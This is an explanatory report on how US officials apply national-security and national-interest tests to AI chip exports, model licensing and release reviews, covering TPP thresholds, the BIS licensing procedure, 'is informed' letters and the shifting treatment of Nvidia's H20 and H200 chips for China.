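# National-interest and national-security tests in frontier AI licensing, export and release decisions

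## What is a national-security test, and which AI decisions does it govern?

A national-security test is a legal standard that lets officials allow, delay or forbid something depending on whether they think it would harm the country's defence or safety. Governments have long applied such tests to weapons and to civilian goods with military uses. Since 2022 the United States has applied them to artificial intelligence, first to the chips that companies use to train and run AI models and later to the models themselves. The phrase "the national interest" also appears in many of the same decisions, and the law seldom defines either that phrase or "national security".

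Some AI controls leave officials little to judge. A company that wants to sell an AI chip to China can tell from the chip's datasheet whether it needs a licence, mainly by working out the chip's total processing performance (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls on civilian goods with military uses, generally requires a licence for chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more (*Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, 2025). It also requires one for some weaker chips that pack enough performance into a small area. TPP is twice the number of trillions of multiply-and-add operations that the chip can in theory perform each second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip capable of 150 trillion such operations a second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 2 ×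 150 × 16 = 4,800, which just meets the threshold.

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered the AI company Anthropic to stop exporting two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to any destination or foreign national without a licence. Anthropic could not have predicted this order by calculation. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Six days after the order, in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of the House of Representatives asked him what "standards, criteria, and evidentiary thresholds" he had used.

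### Rules and open-ended tests

The chip threshold is a rule, a legal test whose result anyone can work out in advance from stated facts. Lutnick applied an open-ended test, which names a goal, such as national security, and leaves the decision-maker to judge what meets it. Legal scholars usually call this a "standard". *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes the two by timing. Lawmakers decide the content of a rule before people act, while whoever applies a standard decides its content afterwards.

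Kaplow separated the distinction between rules and standards from the question of how simple or complicated a law is. The BIS entry for AI chips carries notes on transistor counts, packaging firms and approved chip designers that few people outside the industry could follow. It is still a rule, because a specialist with the right documents can reach the answer alone. "Detrimental to national security" is easy to read, but it is a standard because even a specialist cannot confidently predict how an official will apply it.

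A rule still requires judgement. BIS had to decide that 4,800 was the right threshold, and its official reason for the control, "regional stability", is open-ended. BIS makes this judgement once, in public, and it binds everyone until BIS changes it, but a fixed threshold will catch some harmless sales and miss some harmful ones.

Many of the controls now in force combine numerical thresholds with official discretion. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), set ceilings for chips bound for China: a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. If a chip is under both ceilings and the exporter meets a list of conditions on supply and security, officials stop presuming that they will refuse a licence and consider the application case by case. A BIS rule from November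 2026 also combines the two. It requires a licence when an exporter knows that chips are going to a data centre that gives Chinese companies, among others, access to more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power, about what 2,500 chips at the 4,800 line would supply. But BIS can also require a licence by telling an exporter that a shipment carries an "unacceptable risk" of ending up in such a data centre, as the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. An exporter can check the first condition against its own records, but it learns that the second applies only if BIS contacts it.

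### National security, foreign policy and the national interest

Officials and journalists often treat three different tests as one. In a national-security test, officials consider whether a step would harm the country's defence or safety. In a foreign-policy test, they consider whether it would serve the country's relations with other states. In a national-interest test, they weigh all the gains to the country against all the losses, including economic ones.

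Congress separated national-security controls from foreign-policy controls in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), the statute from which BIS draws its main powers. Under the U.S. Code's *Statement of policy* (2018), the United States is to restrict items that would make "a significant contribution to the military potential" of another country, to the detriment of US national security. It may also restrict items where this is necessary to further its foreign policy significantly or to meet its international obligations. Foreign-policy controls can cover ordinary, harmless goods, which a government may withhold to put pressure on another. In both cases officials must first give "full consideration" to the impact on the American economy, so economic cost already has a place in the statute, but as a reason for restraint in using controls.

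The national interest is an older and looser idea. In the Export Administration Act of 1979, the U.S. Congress declared a policy of encouraging trade with all countries except those with which the President had found trade to be "against the national interest". In a 2024 law that tightened export controls on Iran, Congress instead made the national interest a ground for waiving restrictions. The Secretary of Commerce may waive the law's licence requirements after finding that a waiver is in the national interests of the United States, provided that the Secretary sends four congressional committees a report with the reasons. The law defines "part", "component" and "equipment", but not "national interests".

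The sale of Nvidia's H200 chip to China shows how one export can fail the first test and pass the third. The Biden administration had heavily restricted sales of advanced chips to China because, as DW reported, it was concerned that the Chinese military could use them. An official who asks only whether the H200 would add to China's military potential has good grounds to refuse. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that he would allow the sales, and the reasons he gave were of another kind. In the post that the Washington Examiner's *Trump OKs sale of Nvidia AI chips to China and threatens Mexico* (2025) quoted, he promised that 25 per cent would go to the United States and that the policy would support American jobs and manufacturing. Officials also believed that sending no American chips at all would help Huawei, Nvidia's Chinese competitor, to sell its own, according to an unnamed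 source in The Standard's *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China Trump says*. Add these gains to the scale and the sale may well pass, even if the official who approves it agrees with the one who refused about everything the chip can do. (A foreign-policy test would have turned on something else again. Trump wrote that he had told President Xi of the decision, and that Xi had "responded positively".)

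The government did not, however, describe the decision in those terms. Trump wrote that the sales would take place under conditions that kept national security strong. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) went further and stated that the purpose of the sales was to strengthen national security, while the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, said that they would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". ECRA partly supports this reasoning, since it states that national security requires the United States to maintain its leadership in science and technology. But officials can use leadership to justify both tighter and looser controls. BIS cited that passage in January 2025 when it expanded its controls on AI chips, and a year later it appealed to American leadership in AI to relax them. If leadership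 counts as security, officials can make most economic arguments under a national-security test without mentioning the national interest. Readers therefore need to look at the reasons officials give as well as the national-security label.

### Licensing, export control and public release

Such tests govern three kinds of decision about AI. One is licensing in the general sense, where a company needs the government's permission before it may act. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes such a system for frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. It calls the system approval regulation and cites aircraft, medicines and nuclear reactors as precedents. A developer would have to demonstrate safety through extensive testing and threat analysis before putting a product on the market. The government could require its approval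 before the developer trains a model, distributes copies of it, or lets customers use it over the internet.

Export control governs who abroad, and which foreigners inside the country, may have something. It also works through licences, which often causes confusion, but an American firm that buys an H200 chip for use in Ohio needs no export licence. However, if a company in California discloses controlled technology or source code to a foreign engineer who works there, US law treats the disclosure as an export to the engineer's home country, known as a deemed export.

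The remaining kind of decision is about public release, meaning when and to whom a developer offers a model. (Export lawyers use "release" differently, for the disclosure to a foreigner just described.) Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, created a procedure for such decisions. It asks developers to let the government examine certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure, receive them. The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), stresses that the review is voluntary and stops short of formal licensing. Voluntary review can still delay a launch. Later in June, OpenAI postponed the full launch of its model GPT-5.6 at the government's request and offered it only to a small group of vetted partners, whose details it shared with the authorities. Sam Altman,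 the company's chief executive, did not object to the safety testing, but he said in TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors* that he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". The public launch followed in July, after more testing and meetings.

An export control can have the same effect as withdrawing a model from the market. Lutnick's June export-control directive applied on paper only to foreigners, but Anthropic responded by switching the two models off for everyone.

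### Weights, hosted access and open weights

How much control a government can have over a model depends on what the developer has handed over. Training produces the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that, together with the model's design, make up the whole working model. Anyone with a copy can run it on their own machines without asking the developer. Weights resemble a physical good in this respect, and export law fits them fairly well. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that giving a foreigner access to weights probably counts as a release of technology. BIS tried to remove any doubt in January 2025 with the AI Diffusion Rule, which added the unpublished weights of certain advanced models to its control list. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule and completed the rescission in November 2026.

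Most customers have hosted access, which means they never receive the weights and instead send requests over the internet to a model running on computers that the provider owns or rents. Practical control is strongest here, because the provider can screen requests, block a customer or shut the service down worldwide, as Anthropic did within hours of receiving Lutnick's letter. The legal basis for control is much weaker, because nothing resembling a good or a blueprint changes hands. BIS had advised for years that a company which merely provides computing capacity falls outside its export regulations, since it ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) treats the November 2026 rule on data centres as a significant exception to that advice. Hosted access can also leak a little of a model's capability, because a rival can ask the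 model a huge number of questions and train its own on the answers, a practice known as distillation.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download. Google and the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek all released such models in April 2026. After publication, a government has little left to control, because users can run the model without a provider and no order can recall the copies. The export regulations also exempt software that its makers have already distributed widely. A government that wants to restrict an open-weight model therefore has to act before the developer publishes it or restrict the chips needed to run it.

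### How AI came under these tests

National-security controls on AI applied first to chips. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) introduced licence requirements for advanced computing chips and for items bound for Chinese supercomputers. BIS argued that China was putting vast resources into modernising its armed forces, partly by adapting civilian technology for military use, and that computing power would help it do so. Because the rule controlled an input to AI, officials needed to know only how much computation a chip could supply, which chip makers already published, and not what any particular model could do.

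The models drew attention because of their skill at breaking into computers. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because of its hacking abilities, and gave it only to selected organisations under a programme called Project Glasswing. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) reports that Mozilla used the model to fix 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had found. Across some 50 partners, Mythos flagged over 10,000 serious flaws that nobody had known about, and it could write working attacks on its own. An enemy who finds such flaws before defenders patch them can use them against banks, hospitals and power grids. The executive order followed within two months. Reuters' *OpenAI set to launch most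 capable GPT model after delayed rollout* reports that by July Chinese authorities were discussing with their own technology companies whether to restrict foreign access to China's best models.

Hacking skill is much harder to write into a rule than processing speed. The executive order provides for tests to decide whether a model's cyber capabilities make it a "covered frontier model", the category subject to the 30-day review. But those tests are classified, and the order leaves officials to define the category. In October, Conner (2026) reported in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* that the administration had still not published its review framework and that it remained unclear which models the framework covered.

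## How does a US export licence get decided?

Congress set broad aims for export control in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) and left officials to decide what serves them. When an American company applies to sell AI chips abroad, officials judge the application under a procedure set by an executive order that President Clinton signed in 1995 and by the regulations that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses to carry it out. The procedure is detailed and specifies how many days each department has to reply.

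### The statute's own words

The policy section of the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) requires officials to consider the economic cost of export controls and permits controls "only to the extent necessary" for national security or foreign policy. Congress used the same wording in the Export Administration Act of 1979, where it also declared a policy of minimising uncertainty in export controls. In ECRA, Congress called for a system that is "transparent, predictable, and timely", but in the same sentence it called for the flexibility to meet new threats. Officials can therefore cite that sentence whether they publish a detailed rule or act without one.

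How strict "only to the extent necessary" is depends on what the controls are supposed to achieve, and Congress listed many objectives. Officials may use controls to keep goods out of weapons programmes and terrorist attacks, to preserve America's "qualitative military superiority", to strengthen its defence industry and to protect human rights. They must also keep American companies competitive in world markets, and they should limit controls that the United States imposes alone on goods that foreign suppliers widely sell. Congress allowed officials to use their powers "only in furtherance of all of the objectives" in the section. These objectives often conflict, since a control that keeps a chip from a rival army also takes a customer from an American chip maker. Congress did not rank them, so the official handling each case must decide which matter most.

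ECRA grants equally wide powers. The Secretary of Commerce, in consultation with the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy, keeps lists of controlled items and of foreign persons who threaten national security. The Secretary can require licences, attach conditions to them and revoke them, and can take "any other action as is necessary" that no law forbids. Only one provision comes close to fixing the result. Under it, the Secretary "shall deny" an application for any activity that would make a "material contribution" to foreign nuclear explosives, missiles, or chemical or biological weapons. Even then, somebody has to judge what is material, and ECRA has no similar instruction for AI chips or models.

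Congress could define a harm precisely when it wanted to. The licensing section of the U.S. Code tells Commerce to refuse any export that would have a "significant negative impact" on the defence industrial base, the companies and workers that supply the armed forces. It then lists what counts:

- a fall in the supply of an American-made item that a federal agency is likely to buy for national security;
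- a fall in American production of something that came out of government research;
- a loss of jobs for Americans whose skills such production needs.

An economist with the right data could test an export against that list, but nobody could test one against "national security", because Congress never defined it. The 2021 edition of the U.S. Code defines 14 terms for the whole act, including "dual-use", "export", "technology" and "foreign person" (which excludes foreigners with permanent residence in the United States). The 14 do not include "national security", "foreign policy" or "military potential".

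The same gap affects ECRA's section on "emerging and foundational technologies", which Congress wrote to bring new inventions under control before they reach the usual lists. The President must run a process to identify technologies that are "essential to the national security of the United States", and Commerce must then control them. Congress defined neither "emerging" nor "foundational", but it did require officials to consider how far other countries have developed a technology, whether controls would slow its spread and how they would affect American developers. The public must also have a chance to comment. Once officials have identified a technology, however, Commerce can impose interim controls without waiting for a published regulation, by informing a person that an export requires a licence.

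### An application for AI chips

Suppose an American company wants to sell 500 chips to a cloud-computing firm in China. Each chip has a total processing performance (TPP) of 16,000 and a memory bandwidth of 5,000 gigabytes a second. The company first needs the chip's Export Control Classification Number, the code that links a product to the controls on it. It can work this out from the datasheet or ask the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which has 14 days to answer under *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, the part of the export regulations that governs licensing. The chip's TPP is well above the 4,800 threshold, so the sale needs a licence.

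Once BIS enters a company's application in its processing system, it has nine days to check the classification, ask for anything missing, and either decide the case itself or refer it to other departments. Under the regulations, BIS should decide without referral where it can, but Defense, State and Energy have the right to review any application. Defense and State have the closest interest in AI chips, which BIS controls for "regional stability". Energy looks mainly at nuclear items and can tell BIS which types of application it does not need to see.

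The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) considers the chip, its intended use, the reliability of every party to the sale and any intelligence about them. It can also order a pre-licence check, in which officials try to establish who the customer is and whether the application is truthful. If the Chinese government blocks the check, BIS takes that into account. Such checks are rare; BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* counts 54 in fiscal year 2025, while BIS processed about 30,500 applications in the calendar year.

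Each department has 30 days to recommend approval or denial. A department that wants a denial must explain why and cite both a statute and a regulation, and one that misses the deadline counts as having no objection. Departments therefore need the facts quickly. *Export Controls* (2025), a Government Accountability Office audit for Congress, found that BIS did not give the other departments ready access to all the relevant information, which it kept in several classified and unclassified systems.

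If Defense wants to refuse the sale and Commerce wants to allow it, the case goes to the Operating Committee. Its chair, whom the Commerce Secretary appoints, hears the departments and decides alone. *Administration of Export Controls* (Clinton, 1995) lets the losing department appeal three times, first to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, where officials at assistant-secretary level vote, then to the Export Administration Review Board, where the Secretaries vote, and finally to the President. The order requires the Board to consider foreign policy, national security, the domestic economy and the spread of weapons, but doesn't specify how much weight to give each.

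| Stage | Who acts | Days allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check | BIS | 9 | 9 |
| Recommendations | Defense, State and Energy | 30 | 39 |
| Decision on a disagreement | Chair of the Operating Committee | 14 | 53 |
| Time to appeal | Dissenting department | 5 | 58 |
| Vote | Advisory Committee on Export Policy | 11 | 69 |
| Time to appeal | Dissenting department | 5 | 74 |
| Vote | Export Administration Review Board | 11 | 85 |
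| Time to appeal to the President | Dissenting department | 5 | 90 |

The stages add up to 90 days, which is how long BIS has to decide an application or send it to the President. The President has no deadline. At every level, the decision below stands unless someone appeals in time. The first appeal must come from a Senate-confirmed official (or someone acting in such a post), and later ones must come from the head of a department. This gives Commerce an advantage, because its chair makes the first decision and the other departments have to use their leaders' time to overturn it.

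An application can take much longer than 90 days without breaking the rules. The clock stops while the applicant answers questions, while officials carry out a pre-licence check and while they wait for a foreign government's assurances about how the customer will use the goods. Clinton's original order listed five such exceptions, and the current regulations list eight. The Bureau of Industry and Security also treats some of the limits loosely. Both the order and the regulations give the chair of the Operating Committee at most 14 days, but the bureau's *Operating Committee (OC)* page describes 14 days as the average.

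An exporter can do little when officials miss the deadline. In ECRA, Congress made the procedures in Clinton's order compulsory only for emerging and foundational technologies. For everything else, it recorded a non-binding "sense of Congress" that officials should follow them. The 30-day time limit in ECRA's licensing section is also only a sense of Congress. CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey of technology exporters by a Washington think tank, is therefore only partly right to describe the order as codified by ECRA. Clinton's order expressly gives companies no rights that they can enforce against the government, and ECRA exempts most licensing decisions from ordinary judicial review.

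BIS can approve the application for the 500 chips, deny it or return it without action. It returns an application that is too incomplete to process or when the exporter turns out to need no licence. An approved licence states the number of chips and their value, normally lasts four years and may carry conditions on who can use the chips. The departments negotiate these conditions, but officials outside BIS told GAO that BIS had sometimes removed agreed conditions without consulting them. BIS replied that the conditions were redundant or conflicted with its standard terms. BIS can revise, suspend or revoke any licence without notice, and can order back a shipment already on its way.

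If BIS decides to refuse, it must send the company an "intent to deny" letter within five days. The letter gives the legal basis and mentions any changes that might save the application. The company has 20 days to respond. Unless BIS changes its mind, the denial becomes final 45 days after the letter, and the company then has 45 days to appeal. BIS must also explain the specific considerations behind the refusal, but only as far as national security and foreign policy allow, so the company may not learn the details.

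### Licence review policies

BIS often announces in advance how it will review a type of application. Under a presumption of approval, officials grant the licence unless they find a reason to refuse it. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse it unless the applicant persuades them to make an exception. In a case-by-case review, they start with no presumption.

A company that faces a presumption of denial can plan on losing the sale, and one that has a presumption of approval can start taking orders, though either may turn out to be wrong. Under case-by-case review, a company has almost no basis for predicting whether BIS will approve the licence. The company with the 500 chips could get case-by-case review under the policy of January 2026, which Miller & Chevalier's *BIS export controls 2025 year review and 2026 mid year update* (2026) describes as a relaxation of controls. Its chips fall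 under the ceilings of 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes a second, though it would also have to meet the other conditions. If it redesigned the chip to reach 22,000 TPP, the presumption of denial would return.

Outcomes can also change a great deal from one administration to the next. Companies on the Entity List, a list of foreign parties that BIS considers a threat to national security or foreign policy, need licences for many American goods. According to BIS's annual report, the Biden administration granted more than 2,100 licences for such companies, an average of more than 500 a year, mostly for Huawei and the Chinese chip maker SMIC. In the last nine months of 2025 BIS granted 16 new ones, for unusual situations such as winding down business in sanctioned countries. BIS accuses its predecessors of "rubber-stamping". The figures show a large change in policy, but not how much more likely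 BIS became to refuse a given application, because the report doesn't give the number of applications in either period and some exporters may have stopped applying once they expected a refusal.

### How many applications succeed, and how long they take

BIS refuses very few applications outright. The latest breakdown in the press covers fiscal year 2023, when BIS processed 37,943 applications. It approved 85 per cent, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* (2026), and denied 2 per cent, according to Marine Link. BIS presumably returned the remaining applications, about 13 per cent or nearly 5,000, without action. The annual report for 2025 gives no such breakdown. These figures cover every kind of product that BIS licenses, so they are weak evidence of the odds for an AI chip bound for China.

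| | 2023 (fiscal year) | 2024 (calendar year) | 2025 (calendar year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications processed | 37,943 | n/a | about 30,500 |
| Approved | 85% | n/a | n/a |
| Denied | 2% | n/a | n/a |
| Average processing time | 38 days | 60 days | 62 days |

The delays have become a political issue. In July 2026 the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published a letter to the head of BIS complaining that the agency had slowed approvals "to a trickle". The letter compared an average processing time of 62 days in 2025 with 38 days in 2023. Those figures are accurate, but they leave out 2024, when the average had already reached 60 days by BIS's figures, before the Trump administration took office. The agency also points out that a 43-day government shutdown interrupted its work in 2025.

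But an average of finished cases leaves out the applications that are still waiting, which exporters complain about most. *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026), a survey by the US-China Business Council, an association of American companies that do business with China, describes applications that have waited for one to two years. Of the companies surveyed, 56 per cent said comparable licences had taken one to three months before the current administration. Only 30 per cent thought BIS followed its own procedures and timelines to a great or moderate extent, against 47 per cent for the other export control agencies. The council's members have an interest in faster approvals and probably file more contentious applications than most exporters, so the survey is better evidence of long delays in the China trade than of delays in general. Chip companies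 waited an average of 76 days to export to close allies such as Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom in the first half of 2025, according to industry data in Transport Topics.

A shortage of staff may explain part of this. BIS's budget roughly doubled between 2013 and 2024, but GAO found that funded positions in the branch that reviews licences only rose from 217 to 218. According to the senators' letter, the Commerce Department has since lost about a fifth of its staff. A long delay can stop a sale as effectively as a denial. It also means officials don't have to write an intent-to-deny letter, so the company gets no reasons to answer and no decision to appeal.

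### The "is informed" letter

BIS can also impose a licence requirement by sending a company an "is informed" letter, which says that a particular export now needs a licence even if the published rules allow it without one. The letter can cover one customer, one product or a whole country, and in June 2026 one covered every foreign person in the world. It is not formally a ban, because the company can still apply for a licence, but the company must stop the exports it covers until it gets one.

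A single line of ECRA provides for these letters. It requires Commerce to maintain processes to inform people that they need a licence, "either individually by specific notice" or by amending a regulation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) describes the power more narrowly, as one over activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction. ECRA does contain a notice power of that kind, aimed at Americans who support foreign weapons projects, but the general provision has no such limit. This matters for AI because few uses of a chatbot or a data centre have anything to do with such weapons. BIS's regulations can set narrower conditions for particular letters, but these can be open-ended too, like the "unacceptable risk" test in its rule on data centres.

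The power belongs to the Secretary of Commerce. BIS ordinarily issues the letters, though Lutnick sent the June 2026 letter himself. The government does not publish them, probably in part because a letter can reveal a company's customers or what American intelligence knows about them. ECRA requires Commerce to keep the public "appropriately apprised" of changes in policy and regulations, but a notice to one company arguably changes neither. Outsiders usually learn of a letter only if the recipient discloses it or someone leaks it.

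A letter also avoids most of the procedure required for a rule or a licence. BIS publishes its rules in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and they apply to every exporter. A letter binds only the company that receives it, so a competitor with a similar product can keep selling. Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July 2026 that the letters need no formal sign-off from State, Defense and Energy (S&P Global, 2026). This is hard to reconcile with the spirit of ECRA, which requires the Secretary to exercise these powers in consultation with the same three departments. Kessler could reply that Congress required consultation on the process for sending letters, not on each letter. The three departments have a say if the company applies for a licence, but by then the restriction is already in force.

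BIS can use a letter to stop a shipment while officials draft a rule for everyone. This is useful when, for example, BIS learns that a customer is passing chips to a military laboratory, because a regulation would take months and a public notice would warn the customer and its suppliers. Just Security reports that before 2026 Commerce used letters this way fairly regularly for chips and chip-making equipment bound for China. The letters typically dealt with specific customers, and wider public restrictions often followed.

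The case for secrecy is weaker when a letter restricts a product for a whole country, because the policy is then general even though the notice is private. BIS did this in 2025 with Nvidia's H20, a chip the company had been selling to China without a licence. The agency's annual report includes the restriction among its achievements but not in its list of regulatory changes between January and September 2025.

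## How were sales of AI chips to China decided?

From October 2022 to December 2026 the US government repeatedly changed which AI chips Chinese companies could buy. Nearly all of its decisions concerned Nvidia chips, and officials relied mainly on one statute, ECRA. Because the destination, the law and the kind of product stayed the same, most of the changes came from how officials applied the test.

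### The thresholds of 2022 and 2023

BIS's first thresholds, set in October 2022, were based on how fast a chip could calculate and how fast it could exchange data with other chips. A chip needed a licence only if it reached both 4,800 on the scale now called TPP and a transfer rate of 600 gigabytes a second. The transfer rate mattered because companies train large models on thousands of chips that must constantly share their results. Nvidia's A100 reached both thresholds. Nvidia lowered the chip's transfer rate to 400 gigabytes a second and sold this version in China as the A800. It later modified its more powerful H100 in the same way to make the H800. For AI work, the A800 and H800 calculated as fast as the originals.

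In October 2023 BIS dropped the transfer rate from the test. It kept the TPP threshold of 4,800 and added lower thresholds that also depended on performance density, which is a chip's TPP divided by the area of its silicon in square millimetres. Without a density limit, a company could have replaced one powerful chip with several small ones that each stayed under 4,800. The lower thresholds covered data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

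Nvidia then designed the H20. Its TPP is 2,368, and its silicon covers about 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of about 2.9. These figures fell below the thresholds by 32 and 0.3 points respectively, so Nvidia could sell the chip to China without a licence. This was the second time Nvidia had designed a product around the rules, which it could do because it could work out in advance how they would apply.

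### The H20, April to August 2025

The H20 calculates slowly for a modern AI chip but reads data from its memory quickly (it has a high memory bandwidth), so it is better at running a finished model than at training a new one. To generate each word or fragment of a word, a chip typically has to read all of the model's weights. If the weights take up 70 gigabytes, an H20 with a bandwidth of 4,000 gigabytes a second can read them at most about 57 times a second, which limits it to about 57 words or fragments a second for a single user. The H200 has almost seven times the H20's TPP but could generate only about 69.

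BIS had no threshold for memory bandwidth, so it restricted the H20 by letter. Nvidia (2025) disclosed in a stock-market filing that the government told it on 9 April 2025 that the H20 needed a licence for China, and on 14 April that the requirement would last indefinitely. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, the speed of its connections to other chips, or a combination of the two. The government's stated reason was the risk that Chinese buyers would use the chips in a supercomputer or divert them to one. Nellis and Freifeld reported in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* that the Commerce Department also restricted AMD's MI308. Nvidia's $5.5 billion charge covered unsold stock and orders already placed with suppliers. Richard Windsor, an analyst quoted by Mobile World Live, doubted that Nvidia could sell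 such a slow chip anywhere else.

In July the administration signalled that it might allow H20 sales after all, as part of a truce in its trade war with China, according to Fortune (2025). Neither the chip nor the statute had changed in those three months, but the administration was now acting on a foreign-policy reason, the truce, rather than a national-security one, the supercomputer risk. Nvidia still needed a licence for each sale, but it could now expect to get one.

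In August Trump agreed to give Nvidia and AMD their licences if they paid the government 15 per cent of their revenue from the Chinese sales. He said that if he was going to allow the sales, he wanted Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, "to pay us as a country something". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) described the deal as a reversal of his earlier national-security stance. No regulation accompanied the announcement, and Tom's Hardware reported that the White House admitted it was still working out the legality and mechanics of the payment.

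### The H200 and the rule of January 2026

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to China in return for 25 per cent. The announcement had no legal force of its own, and the government carried it out in two steps. On 14 January 2026 Trump imposed a 25 per cent tariff on a narrow group of advanced chips under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president adjust imports that threaten national security. The next day BIS published its rule allowing case-by-case review of chips below 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes a second. A Taiwanese firm makes the H200, so the chips would normally go to China without passing through the United States. BIS now required an American laboratory to test them first, so Nvidia had to import them and pay the tariff.

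BIS named two chips that met its ceilings, the H200 and AMD's MI325X. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes a second, so BIS seems to have chosen the ceilings to fit products already on sale. It did not explain why it would consider a chip with a TPP of 20,900 but not one with 21,100.

In the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security limited case-by-case review to chips that were already on sale in the United States in January 2026. It also required the exporter to meet these conditions:

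- **Disclosure.** The exporter reports how many of the chips it has shipped to American customers and gives their specifications. It must explain any changes to the chip since its launch.
- **American supply.** Exports must not delay any order from an American customer or take up factory capacity, anywhere in the world, that would otherwise make similar or better chips for such customers.
- **Volume.** The total TPP shipped to China and Macau must not exceed half the total TPP of the same product shipped to customers in the United States since its launch.
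- **Use.** The chips must not be for military, military-intelligence, nuclear, missile, chemical-weapon or biological-weapon purposes. No military user or company on the Entity List may have remote access to them.
- **Customer screening.** The exporter obtains a description of how the buyer will keep such users out and submits it to BIS.
- **Remote users.** The exporter lists every intended user who will rent the chips over the internet from China, Russia, Iran or five other named places, or whose parent company is based in one of them.
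- **Trained models.** A buyer that rents out computing power must not pass on the weights of models trained on the chips to users whom the exporter has not disclosed, unless BIS agrees.
- **Physical security.** The exporter describes how the buyer will guard the chips.
- **Testing.** An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States checks the specifications of every shipment, if necessary by testing a sample.

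An exporter can calculate the volume limit in advance. If Nvidia had shipped 800,000 H200s to American customers, it could send at most 400,000 to China. But the limit rises with American sales, so it does not set a fixed maximum for the computing power that China can acquire. BIS said it wanted to prevent China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. Because this test is relative, it could be met even if China's armed forces gained a great deal of computing power.

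The conditions on use address the military concern more directly, but they depend heavily on what Chinese buyers tell American exporters. BIS promised to check the certifications "using any methods it deems appropriate". An exporter that meets every condition still gets only a case-by-case review, and BIS did not say which considerations would count most.

BIS also kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies that wanted the chips for sites outside China. The written policy therefore gave a Chinese company a better chance of getting H200s for a data centre in Beijing than for one in Singapore. BIS gave no reason for this difference either.

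### Did the weaker chip ever face stricter treatment?

The H20 is far weaker than the H200 at calculation but not much weaker in memory bandwidth.

| | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|
| TPP | 2,368 | about 15,800 |
| Memory bandwidth | 4,000 GB/s | 4,800 GB/s |
| Before April 2025 | No licence needed | Licence needed, presumption of denial |
| April to July 2025 | Licence needed, sales stopped | Presumption of denial |
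| August to December 2025 | Licences on offer for 15% of revenue | Presumption of denial until Trump's announcement |
| From January 2026 | Open to vetted buyers | Case-by-case review, 25% tariff |

At any given time before 2026, restrictions on the H200 were at least as strict as those on the H20. But the government stopped H20 sales in April 2025 because of the supercomputer risk, and eight months later Trump approved the H200, which has more than six times the TPP and a higher memory bandwidth. The concern about Chinese supercomputers applied more strongly to the H200. BIS could defend the difference by pointing to safeguards in the January rule that the H20 lacked before April 2025, such as checks on remote users and a limit on volume, but it could have attached similar conditions to H20 licences instead of stopping the sales.

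The January rule also fits the H20 badly. It limits a chip's sales to China to half its American sales, and the H20, which Nvidia designed for China, has few or none. Read literally, the limit could exclude the H20 while allowing hundreds of thousands of H200s. In practice BIS may treat the H20 separately, since the chip's licence requirement came from a letter. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* reports that by November 2026 Nvidia could ship both chips to vetted Chinese firms.

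### What reached China

The US had approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, but few had been delivered by mid-July 2026. On 14 July, Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) also found that deliveries were negligible even though the group of licensed buyers was growing.

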